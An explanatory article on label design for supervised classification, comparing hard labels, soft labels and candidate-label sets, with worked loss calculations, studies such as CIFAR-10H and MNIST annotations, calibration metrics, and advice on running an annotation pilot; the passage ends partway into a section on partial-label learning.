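# How much uncertainty to ask of human annotators

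## What a label records and what it leaves out

Supervised classification is machine learning in which a model learns to sort items into fixed classes from examples that people have already sorted. The items may be photographs, sentences, medical scans or chatbot replies. The people who sort the examples, called annotators, may be crowd workers or specialists. An annotator gives an answer about an item, the task designer turns the answers into a label, and training adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the labels. Annotators are often unsure, and the designer decides how much of that doubt to ask about. If the task doesn't collect it, people who use the labels later have to guess it or do without it.

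Most labelling tasks use forced choice, which means the annotator must pick exactly one class for each item. This produces a hard label, with no record of doubt. A soft label gives every class a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an animal whose hard label amounts to "dog" and whose soft label to "most likely a dog, though it could be a wolf or a coyote". Some tasks let the annotator add a word such as "probably" to a single answer. Both this kind of answer and the plain hard label are coarse labels, because they record little or nothing about doubt.

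*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) compares two ways to build a soft label. One is to ask many annotators for a single class each and use the share of votes that each class receives. The other is to ask each annotator for probabilities and average them. Annotators who give probabilities often leave some unassigned, for example by giving 70% to truck, 20% to automobile and nothing for the remaining 10%. The designer then needs a rule for assigning the remainder, a step known as redistribution. Both methods produce a list of numbers that sums to one, and the training procedure treats the two lists alike.

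### How the label steers the model

A classifier also outputs a probability for each class. Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how far that output is from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the label's probability for class k and qₖ is the model's. This is the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities, each weighted by the label's probability for that class, with the sign reversed. With a hard label, only the labelled class's term remains, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for that class.

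Natural language inference, for example, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) describes as typical an item that 62 of 100 annotators labeled entailment, 25 neutral and 13 contradiction. Standard practice keeps only the majority answer, "entailment". Here are the losses, in natural logarithms, for a model that matches the split and one that is nearly certain.

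| Model's probabilities (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Loss under the hard label | Loss under the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.76 |

The choice of label reverses the ranking. Under the soft label, the lowest loss any model can reach on this item is 0.91, and only a model that reproduces the split reaches it. Under the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the model approaches complete certainty in entailment. The difference comes from the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the gradient on the model's raw class scores as q − p. For the first model, the hard label gives −0.38, 0.25 and 0.13, so the next step raises the score for entailment and lowers the other two. The soft label gives zero for all three classes, so the next step leaves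 the scores unchanged.

Majority voting discards the disagreement between annotators, which one-class answers can preserve as long as the dataset keeps every vote. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that if the training procedure draws one annotator's vote at random each time an item comes up, and applies the ordinary hard-label loss to it, the expected loss equals the soft-label cross-entropy. This method is called de-aggregated training. For the first model, the expected loss is 0.62 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.13 × 2.04, which is again 0.91.

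### Three things that a spread of labels can mean

A soft label of 0.6 for one class and 0.4 for another can arise from very different situations, and the numbers do not show which one produced it.

An annotator may be unsure about a question that has a single true answer. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a cat or a dog, and the annotator leans towards cat with a probability of 0.6. That number is a degree of belief. The animal's species doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and a sharper photograph would settle it.

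Annotators may also disagree even though each is quite sure. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator marks as offensive every time and another marks as inoffensive every time. Here 0.6 is a share of a population, and a different group of annotators could give a different share. Some evidence suggests that confident disagreement is common. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected five annotations for each of 225 inference items and had annotators rate their confidence from 1 to 6. On the text version of the task, mean confidence was only somewhat lower where annotators split three to two (4.67) than where all five agreed (5.39). These are self-reports on items from one narrow category, so they show that annotators can disagree without much doubt, but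 not how often this happens.

The remaining possibility is that several answers are acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers a rater who must answer Yes or No to a question such as whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, but who finds both answers reasonable. If every rater finds both reasonable and six in ten choose Yes, the label is 0.6 Yes and 0.4 No, even though the raters were neither unsure nor in disagreement. Raters with the same views who broke ties differently would produce a different label. Soft labels represent this case poorly even when the designer knows about it, because the probabilities must sum to one. Two fully acceptable answers get 0.5 each, as do two equally likely answers of which only one is correct.

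Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls all of this "human label variation", preferring "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The shared name is useful for arguing against treating every difference as noise, but less useful for deciding what to train on. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. That seems right for the offensive remark, at least if the annotators resemble the people whose views matter. It does not apply to the blurred photograph, because the animal either is a dog or is not. If four annotators in ten answer "dog", their votes are evidence about which is true, and the quality of that evidence depends on how well they can see.

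Plain error obscures all three. People get tired, misread and click the wrong button. Chew and colleagues treat a label as a measurement that combines several components: the reading of the item that most people share, the annotator's own stable reading, the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits, and momentary lapses. They fitted simplified versions of this model to 500 inference items that four annotators labelled and then judged again two months later. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, differences between items were the largest source of variation (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.30 for differences between annotators). When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, the figure for items fell to 0.05 and the figure for annotators rose to 1.19. Four annotators are too few to estimate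 that last figure precisely. Still, the same data can suggest either that the items are hard or that the annotators are inconsistent, depending on what the analyst takes the truth to be.

### Why averaging votes does not recover doubt

Even with many annotators, forced choices can hide individual doubt, because people who are unsure may still all vote the same way. Collins and colleagues give a hypothetical example in response to CIFAR-10H, a collection of image labels that pools about fifty single votes per picture. Suppose every annotator is 51% sure that an image belongs to class A and 49% sure that it belongs to class B. If they must choose one class, they all choose A, and the average is 100% A however many annotators vote. A model that learns from this label moves towards certainty, even though every annotator was nearly undecided.

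The example is extreme, since real people do not all hold exactly the same belief. But even when beliefs vary, the share of votes for A can differ from the annotators' average confidence in A. Suppose their confidence follows a bell curve centred on 51%. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, about 84% of them are more than 50% confident in A and vote for it. If it is five points, about 58% do, although the average confidence is still 51%. The vote share measures how many people lean towards A, and it matches their average confidence only by luck, or if people answer at random in proportion to their beliefs.

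In real data too, the spread of a pooled label doesn't always match the doubt of individual annotators. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, showed annotators images of digits and asked them to mark each of the ten possible digits "yes", "no" or "unsure". The pooled label was unanimous on some images where a few annotators had marked "unsure", and spread out on others where nobody had. To learn about individual doubt, the designer has to ask individuals about it, and whether their answers can be trusted is a separate problem.

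### Coverage and dilution

Asking for more usually means letting annotators name more than one class. A candidate set is the set of all classes that an annotator marks as possible or acceptable for an item. In *Candidate labeling for crowd learning*, Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez (2018) combine these sets by giving each annotator one vote, divided equally among the classes in the set, so a class in a set of two receives half a vote.

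Suppose five annotators label a photograph of a coyote, and the classes are dog, wolf, coyote and fox. Under forced choice, three say wolf, one says dog and one says coyote. When they may give up to two answers, two of the wolf voters add coyote and the third adds dog. The dog voter also adds coyote, while the coyote voter is sure and adds nothing. In a third version, the instructions encourage people to leave nothing out, and everyone ticks all four classes.

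| Answers allowed | Annotators whose answer includes coyote | Weight on coyote | Weight on wolf | Weight on dog | Weight on fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Up to two | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Any number | 5 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second column shows coverage, which is how often the right answer is among those an annotator gave. Coverage can only rise as annotators add answers. The weight on the right answer rises at first, because the annotators' second choices were good, and then falls. By the last row, every annotator has included the right answer, but the label contains no information. Dilution is this loss of learning signal when weight is spread over answers that don't warrant it. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues build the same tradeoff into their simulated annotators, where a larger limit on the size of an annotator's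 set makes both the correct class and wrong ones more likely to appear.

Some of the spread in a label can be informative. If the photograph really could show a wolf, the weight on wolf is information about the picture, whereas the weight on fox comes from the instructions. Asking annotators for too little uncertainty risks low coverage and a model that is overconfident and brittle, meaning that its accuracy or calibration drops sharply when inputs, or the doubt expressed about them, differ from those in training. Asking for too much takes more of the annotators' time and may blur the label. The right amount depends on how good people's second and third answers are, which is an empirical question.

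### Measures of a model's uncertainty

Studies in this area score models in several ways, and the choice of score can decide which kind of label appears to win.

*Cross-entropy against soft labels* is the training loss described above, computed on items the model has not seen. Lower is better, but the lowest possible value depends on how much the annotators disagree.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* removes that dependence by subtracting the entropy of the human label from the cross-entropy, so it is zero when the model matches the human distribution. For the nearly certain model in the first table, it is 1.76 − 0.91 = 0.85.

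The *Brier score* sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the label's across classes, then averages these sums over items. The nearly certain model scores 0.20 against the 62/25/13 split, and the matching model scores zero.

*Expected calibration error* measures calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. It groups predictions by the probability of the model's top class, takes the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

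Expected calibration error needs the most care. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, shows that a model can score a perfect zero by answering "cat" with 70% confidence for every picture in a set where 70% of the pictures are cats. Human disagreement adds another problem, because "correct" normally means "equal to the majority vote". Suppose annotators split 62/25/13 on each of a hundred items, with entailment as the majority label. A model that reproduces the split by giving entailment 0.62 each time agrees with the majority on every item, so its accuracy is 100%, its confidence is 62%, and its error is 0.38. A model that gives entailment 0.98 has an error of only 0.02.

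In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty to two readings of a predicted probability. A value of 0.62 can mean that the answer has a 62% chance of being right, or that 62% of people would choose it. Expected calibration error tests the first reading, and the other three measures test the second when computed against human soft labels.

The two readings rank models differently in experiments. Kohli trained language models on inference items with 100 annotations each. Models that learned from majority votes had the lower expected calibration error, 0.036 against 0.098 for models that learned from the full distributions. But the models that learned from the full distributions had the lower Kullback-Leibler divergence, 0.136 against 0.226. Kohli also measured dilution by trying label smoothing, which spreads some of the majority class's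 weight evenly over all classes, by the same amount on every item. With heavy smoothing, the divergence on the most disputed third of items fell to 0.143, slightly better than the 0.167 with human soft labels. On the clearest third, it was 0.265, against 0.121 with the human labels.

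## Judging whether coarse labels are enough

Coarse labels cost less than any richer format, so a designer needs a reason to ask for more. The usual reason is that hard labels make a model brittle by pushing it towards certainty on clear and doubtful items alike. Suppose a photograph shows a dog that could pass for a cat, and the label is "dog". The model learns to treat cat-like features as reliable evidence of a dog. This may do little harm on photographs much like those in training, but on less familiar ones the same features may belong to a cat, and the model will then be confident and wrong. Its cross-entropy loss is 4.6 when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, but only 1.6 when it gives 0.2.

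Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on inference items, polite and impolite messages, and ambiguous photographs, once with majority votes and once with the full distribution of votes. With majority votes, the loss on held-out items stopped improving or began to rise earlier, a sign that the models were overfitting.

### Fifty judgements per photograph

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that softer labels help. It introduced CIFAR-10H, a collection of 511,400 crowd workers' judgements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Each worker sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names, so every judgement was a forced choice. Each image received about 51 judgements. The images measure only 32 by 32 pixels,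 which was useful because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects.

The team then trained eight kinds of image classifier on the vote shares and, for comparison, on the original CIFAR-10 labels. Each training run used 9,000 images. The test sets moved step by step away from the training images. The nearest consisted of 50,000 other CIFAR-10 photographs. The farthest, ImageNet-Far, put unfamiliar things under the old class names, such as zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer". These are the averages over the eight classifiers:

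| Test images | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, original labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels helped every classifier on every test set, but the gain in accuracy was small, and a model that misclassifies about half of ImageNet-Far is not robust in practice. Soft labels changed the models' confidence more than their answers, making them far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

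The results on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a model, follow the same pattern. One attack shifts every pixel slightly, in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss. Under this attack, soft labels roughly halved the cross-entropy. Accuracy rose for five of the eight classifiers, in the best case from 17% to 29%, but fell slightly for two and did not change for one. Under a stronger attack that repeats such steps many times, the loss climbed more slowly with soft labels, but accuracy still fell to 1%, compared with 0% with hard labels.

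In a further experiment with much more data, Peterson and colleagues first trained the classifiers on 50,000 ordinary hard labels, then continued training on the smaller set with either hard or soft labels. On held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, scored against the original labels, hard labels now matched or beat soft labels on cross-entropy for all eight classifiers. On a fresh collection of similar photographs, soft labels still did better for all eight, by a large margin for an older design (0.50 against 0.60 with hard labels) but by almost nothing for the most advanced (0.27 against 0.28).

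The same experiment also averaged the votes within each class to produce ten soft labels, so every cat photograph received the same one. On the new photographs, these class-level labels came within 0.03 of the image-level labels for every classifier and did better for two. Image-level labels were still better at predicting how people would vote on a particular picture. Much of the benefit on new photographs may therefore come from learning which classes resemble each other. A designer can estimate these resemblances from a modest sample, without collecting fifty votes on every image.

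### Corrected labels or softer ones

The comparison with the original CIFAR-10 labels does not show what caused the gains. If most of the fifty annotators reject an image's original label, a model trained on their votes gets a label that is both corrected and softer, and either change could raise its accuracy. Separating the two effects requires a third set of labels that keeps only the majority choice from the new votes.

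Pavlovic and colleagues used this control in their study of digits. They selected about 5,500 images from MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, a synthetic set in which one model generated each image by blending two digits and another model's probabilities supplied the label. They chose the images so that easy, ambiguous and hard ones were all well represented. Each of 480 annotators judged about 70 images, so each image had roughly six annotators. (An appendix gives 160 annotators, but only 480 fits that workload.) In the soft labels, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes".

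The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones. The team trained three small networks, six times each, on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The table gives the accuracy gains in percentage points, measured against the new majority, and each range covers the three networks.

| Test images | Gain from original to new majority labels | Further gain from majority to soft labels |
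|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators split | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators split | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

On MNIST, correcting the labels made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because so few labels changed. On the synthetic images where annotators agreed, corrected labels account for most of the gain, and without the control all of it would have looked like an effect of softness. Softness adds something in every row, but on MNIST the gains are modest relative to the variation between runs, and they are statistically significant only on the disputed images and only for the two more capable networks. The synthetic rows are harder to interpret because the original labels were already soft, so the middle column reflects both a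 switch from model labels to human ones and a switch from soft labels to hard ones.

Softness had a larger effect on how closely the models matched the spread of human answers. The next table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human labels for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks.

| Test images | Original labels | New majority | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
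| MNIST, split | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic, unanimous | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Synthetic, split | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Compared with majority labels, soft labels cut LeNet's divergence by about half or more on images where annotators disagreed, but gave no real advantage where they agreed. Some of that reduction is expected, because training on soft labels directly reduces divergence on the training images. However, the Brier score, which none of the models trained on, also improved on the disputed images, from 0.28 to 0.19 on MNIST and from 0.24 to 0.16 on the synthetic set.

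The model-generated soft labels for the synthetic images poorly matched what people saw. After training on them, LeNet agreed with the generated labels on 88% of the disputed test images but with the human majority on only 56%. After training on human soft labels, it agreed with the human majority on 65%. The uncertainty in the generated labels also had little to do with human uncertainty. If a network is less confident about the images that people are unsure of, its confidence should have a strongly negative correlation with the share of annotators who marked "unsure". For one of the other networks, this correlation was −0.72 after training on human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with generated ones.

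These networks are small, each dataset has about 2,000 training images, and digits are simpler than most things people label. Larger models, or models trained on more data, may gain less from soft labels. The team deliberately included many hard images, so an ordinary sample of digits would show a smaller average benefit. The annotators came from France, Germany and the United States, where people write digits in broadly similar ways. The team also trained four kinds of network on natural photographs, and the models' confidence again varied less between training runs with soft labels than with majority labels.

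Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran the missing control for accuracy and calibration on photographs. They trained on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and compared soft labels with the majority label from the same votes. They also tried label smoothing and mixup, neither of which needs extra annotators. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Cross-entropy against human labels |
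|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.73 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.63 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.55 |
| Human soft labels | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.51 |

Soft labels gave 1.2 points higher accuracy than majority votes. The gain was about the same in the 2019 study, so corrected labels do not explain it. Soft labels also cut the calibration error by almost three quarters. But mixup gave the highest accuracy and needed no extra votes, so for photographs like these, a designer who cares only about the top answer has better options than asking fifty people.

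### When "probably" has to become a number

Systems that take people's answers as input after training can fail when users are less sure than the training labels were. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied models that first predict features a person can check, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the class from those features. A user who spots a wrong feature can correct it, and the model recalculates its answer. In training, a feature normally has the value 1 (present) or 0 (absent), but an unsure user might want to enter 0.7.

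The bird experiments used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species with 28 groups of features. Its annotators chose values in each group and marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use "probably", the designer must choose a number for it and then decide which other values the annotator considered possible. Suppose there are six possible beak shapes, an annotator answers "probably dagger-shaped", and the designer reads "probably" as 0.7. On a narrow reading, one similar shape gets the remaining 0.3 and the other four get zero. On a broad reading, each of the other five shapes gets 0.3, and the total is 2.2 even though the bird has only one beak shape. The model allows this because it treats each shape as a separate yes-or-no feature.

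Both decisions affected how well the model identified species. When models had been trained only on features marked as certain, the number chosen for "probably" sometimes changed their accuracy dramatically. Assuming broad doubt could lower accuracy substantially, and Collins and colleagues think this was likely because it made annotators seem less sure than they were. The annotators had recorded that they were unsure, but not how unsure or between which values. Averaging the annotations over all birds of a class worked markedly better than using individual marks, many of which were sparse or careless. The models also performed poorly with CUB-S, a set of full probabilities that the team collected for some of the same birds, so collecting more detail did not remove the problem.

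Training on moderately uncertain features made the models more tolerant of uncertain users. The clearest test is UMNIST, a simulated task in which each item consists of ten images of a handwritten 0 or 1 and the model must count the ones. A setting called δ controls the uncertainty. The feature value is a random number between 0 and δ for a 0, and between 1 − δ and 1 for a 1. The program also blends each image with the opposite digit to a matching degree. Models trained with a δ of 0 did much worse when users' corrections had a δ of 0.6. Training with a δ of 0.2 or 0.4 improved accuracy when the users' δ was 0.4 or 0.6, but training with much higher values reduced it.

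A likely explanation is how δ changes the range of values each label can take. At a δ of 0.4, a 0 gets a value below 0.4 and a 1 gets a value above 0.6, so the label conveys doubt but still identifies the digit. Above 0.5, the two ranges overlap, and some values could belong to either digit. This dilution begins well before δ reaches 1, where the value carries no information.

The team found a similar pattern when it added artificial doubt to CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays annotated with 14 medical observations. About 5% of CheXpert's annotations also have real "uncertain" marks. The value assigned to these marks in training made little difference, probably because they were so rare. Their value at test time mattered more. The models did worse when "uncertain" was set to zero, the same as "absent", than when it had its own value. Where doubt is rare, a single "uncertain" mark may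 be detailed enough, as long as nobody later converts it to "absent".

Simulated doubt of this kind is spread evenly across features, whereas real doubt clusters on particular birds and X-rays, so the best δ in a simulation does not carry over to real annotators. More generally, if users will enter their own doubts, the training data should contain doubts of a similar size. This mismatch cannot arise with a classifier that takes only images as input, though its designer still has to choose a number for "probably" before training on that label.

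### Where hard labels suffice

Hard labels work well when items are clear, because the soft label is then nearly the same as the hard one. Peterson and colleagues found that most of the human uncertainty in CIFAR-10H lay in about 30% of the images. For the other 70%, the extra votes mostly repeated the first one.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measures how much hard labels affect a whole task. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident models, divides the model's raw class scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes every prediction less certain. Dogah fitted T twice for each model, first to hard labels and then to the full distribution of human answers, and compared the two Brier scores, both computed against the human answers on held-out items. The difference shows how much worse the predictions are when T is fitted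 to hard labels.

The difference was only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H, but 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI, the collection of inference items that Kohli also used. For photographs, calibrating on the human answers gave a temperature T about 1.3 times as high as calibrating on hard labels. For language, it was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high. If a three-class model is 98% certain after calibration on hard labels, with the rest split evenly, raising T by a factor of 1.3 lowers its certainty to 94%, and raising it by a factor of 3 lowers it to 70%.

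The language figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary text, because ChaosNLI consists of substantially ambiguous items. The models also matched the majority only 50% to 53% of the time on one half of it, so some of the extra caution makes up for their mistakes. But the contrast with photographs is large enough to suggest checking whether hard labels are adequate for a language task before choosing them.

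Whether coarse labels are enough also depends on how the model will be used. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, soft labels and hard majority labels gave nearly equal accuracy on ambiguous photographs (78.1% and 78.5%) and on politeness (52.0% for both). Soft labels raised accuracy only on inference items, from 51.8% to 55.3%, but they reduced the divergence from human answers on all three tasks. Hard labels will often do if a product shows only the top answer and nobody uses the probabilities. But equal accuracy is not enough to justify hard labels if someone will act on the model's confidence, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a specialist.

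Plentiful data also narrows the gap, as it did when Peterson and colleagues began with 50,000 hard labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) gives some theoretical support for this. In its simplified model of labelling, methods that use aggregated labels are robust but improve more slowly as data grows. Methods that use every annotator's label improve faster if they correctly describe, or can learn, how people produce labels. Slower improvement matters less when examples are easy to collect. However, the paper also finds that separate labels can make well-calibrated models easier to train, so a large dataset justifies hard labels more when the goal is accuracy than when it is calibration.

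Coarse labels are more likely to be enough when there are few classes. With two classes, the designer can turn "probably yes" into a complete soft label by choosing a probability for "yes", because the rest must go to "no". With six beak shapes, the designer would also have to decide how to divide the rest among the other five. But having few classes isn't enough to make hard labels safe, since natural language inference has only three and shows some of the largest losses.

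### Running a pilot

A designer can usually find out whether coarse labels are enough for a task without building a large dataset. A reasonable start is 500 items, drawn at random from the kind of material the model will be used on, with ten annotators each. Annotators choose one class and tick a box if they were unsure, because forced choices alone can hide doubt that everyone shares. That makes 5,000 judgements, about 1% of the number in CIFAR-10H. The CIFAR-10H workers sorted 200 images in about 15 minutes, and at that pace 5,000 judgements would take just over six hours of paid work. Medical scans or long texts would take much longer.

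If annotators agree unanimously on nearly all items and few tick the box, the pilot can stop there, because soft labels would add almost nothing. If the new majority often contradicts the existing labels, as it did on a third of the synthetic digits, the designer should correct those labels first. Otherwise, the next step is Dogah's test with a model trained on hard labels. The designer fits the temperature T on half of the items, once to the majority labels and once to all the votes, and compares the two Brier scores on the other half. Because both temperatures are fitted on the same items, any difference comes from the labels and not from the sample. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how people would split, but this error adds the same expected amount to both Brier scores, so it cancels out of the difference.

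Hard labels can do well on this test and still be inadequate for a model that must pick out doubtful items, because temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every item, doubtful or clear. Kohli measured the correlation across items between the spread of a model's probabilities and the spread of human answers. It was 0.487 for hard labels, 0.491 after temperature scaling, and between 0.446 and 0.489 for five strengths of label smoothing. With human soft labels, it was 0.643. If the model must pick out doubtful items, the pilot should measure this correlation too, and it will need more annotators per item. In Kohli's experiments, training on about 10 annotators per item gave most of the improvement in divergence, but the correlation kept improving until there were 20 to 50.

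If these checks find a problem, a larger trial can show whether soft labels solve it. About 2,000 training items is a sensible size, since Kohli and the digit study both used roughly that many. The designer trains the same model several times on each of four sets of labels: the existing ones, the new majority, the new majority with label smoothing, and the soft labels. The designer should score disputed and unanimous items separately and take some test items from an unfamiliar source, because brittleness appears there. It also helps to reserve some annotators for testing, as Kohli did by training on the answers of 80 annotators and testing against the other 20. This ruled out that the models had merely learned the habits of the annotators used to test them.

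Hard labels are enough for a given task and model unless soft labels beat label smoothing on the disputed items by more than the variation between training runs. If soft labels do better on those items but perform the same elsewhere, the designer can limit extra votes to items where the first few annotators disagree or say they are unsure.

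## Choosing how many alternatives to ask for

If hard labels are too coarse, a designer can ask each annotator for a set of candidate classes instead, which researchers call candidate labelling. The main decision is how many classes to allow in each set.

Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues combine the annotators' sets into one label by giving each class in a set of size s a weight of 1/s, picking the class with the largest total, and breaking ties at random. If every annotator names a single class, this is ordinary majority voting.

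### Shared and separate doubts

Suppose the right answer is A, and three annotators all hesitate between A and B. If each marks both, coverage is 100%, but A and B receive 1.5 votes each, so the random draw picks A only half the time. Now suppose that under forced choice each annotator picks A with probability 0.6. The majority is right when at least two pick A, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

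Forced choice does better here because it records the annotators' leaning towards A, which a candidate set loses by giving both answers the same weight. The gap widens with more annotators: the majority of 21 forced choices is right about 83% of the time, while 21 identical sets still end in a tie.

Candidate sets work better than single labels when annotators are unsure for different reasons. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, describe one worker torn between cheetah and leopard and another torn between cheetah and jaguar. If each can pick only one class, they may pick leopard and jaguar, leaving cheetah with no votes even though both considered it. If each marks both of their candidates, and each mark counts as half a vote, cheetah gets one vote and leopard and jaguar get half a vote each.

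The next table extends this to three annotators. Each considers the right answer and one wrong answer, and picks the right one with probability 0.6 if forced to choose.

| Wrong answers that the three annotators consider | Forced choice is right | Candidate voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | 64.8% | 50% |
| B, B, C | 71.2% | 100% |
| B, C, D | 74.4% | 100% |

One annotator who rules out B is enough to break the tie. Suppose each annotator considers B with probability ε, independently of the others, and otherwise considers a wrong class that no other annotator considers. For three annotators, the two formats perform equally well when ε is about 0.87, and candidate voting is better when ε is lower.

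Candidate voting is less safe than the example suggests, because real annotators' doubts are not independent. If a photograph of a coyote looks like a wolf to one person, it probably looks like a wolf to most people. For that photograph, ε may be close to 1, even if annotators rarely list "wolf" for others. The example also assumes that everyone includes the right answer, but real annotators sometimes leave it out.

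### Simulated annotators

Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues compared the two formats on simulated annotators. For each item, their program draws class probabilities that represent how easy the item is to confuse, and takes the most probable class as the truth. It then gives each annotator a personal version of these probabilities. When the hesitation setting is low, an annotator puts almost all the weight on one class, which may be wrong, and when it is high, the annotator's probabilities match the item's.

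The annotator answers by drawing a class at random from their personal probabilities s times. The distinct classes drawn form the candidate set, so a single draw (s = 1) represents forced choice.

Candidate sets reduced the number of annotators needed, especially with many classes and hard items. With eight classes and easy items, forced choice needed at least ten annotators to match five who gave candidate sets. With 32 classes, forced choice needed about 15 annotators on easy items and 20 on hard ones.

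Another set of simulations used item probabilities from classifiers trained on real datasets. The next table gives the share of items that ended up with a wrong label, for the largest candidate sets tested. "Decided" and "hesitant" are the lowest and highest hesitation settings.

| Items | Annotators | Forced choice | Sets, decided annotators | Sets, hesitant annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10 classes) | 4 | 36.9% | 25.8% | 15.6% |
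| Digits (10 classes) | 8 | 21.6% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| Heart rhythms (13 classes) | 4 | 62.2% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Heart rhythms (13 classes) | 8 | 51.4% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Letters (26 classes) | 4 | 37.6% | 20.5% | 10.9% |
| Letters (26 classes) | 8 | 19.1% | 8.6% | 8.5% |

On all three kinds of item, four hesitant annotators who gave sets of classes did better than eight who had to choose one. This advantage did not hold for four decisive annotators, because someone who puts nearly all the weight on one class can add little with a second answer.

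Larger sets usually did better than smaller ones. The one exception in the table was for letters with eight hesitant annotators, where the error was 8.3% with a smaller limit and 8.5% with the larger one. In the artificial data, smaller sets had a clearer advantage on easy items with extremely hesitant annotators. These annotators' sets all contained the same few likely classes, so the vote ended in a tie, as in the example with A and B.

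These simulations probably overstate the benefit of candidate sets. No real crowd took part, although the team had prepared an experiment in which people would label dog breeds. The bigger problem is that the program simulates forced choice by drawing an answer at random, weighted by the annotator's confidence in each class. A person who is 60% sure of coyote and 40% sure of wolf will normally answer "coyote", but a simulated annotator answers "wolf" 40% of the time. In the artificial data, a very hesitant annotator's favourite class is nearly always the true one, so an annotator who named it would make almost no mistakes.

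The random draw also explains why hesitation made almost no difference to forced choice in the results. On average, a single draw follows the item's probabilities whatever the hesitation setting. In the simulations based on real datasets, the program averages the classifier's probabilities with a uniform distribution, so about half of the simulated forced choices are blind guesses. People reading digits do much better than that. The simulations give good reason to expect candidate sets to help when there are many classes and few annotators, but their figures are a poor guide to the size of the gain.

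### When a wrong answer regularly accompanies the right one

The problem of A and B also arises in partial-label learning, where a model learns directly from candidate sets, without a vote. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) provides the standard theory. Its main application was naming faces in television series. A screenplay shows who speaks in a scene but not which face belongs to whom, so every face in the scene gets the same set of possible names.

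The theory depends on the ambiguity degree, ε, which is the highest probability, over all items and classes, that a particular wrong class appears in the set alongside the right one. When ε = 0, every set contains only the right answer. When ε = 1, there is some item for which the same wrong class always appears with the right answer, so that item's sets cannot distinguish the two.

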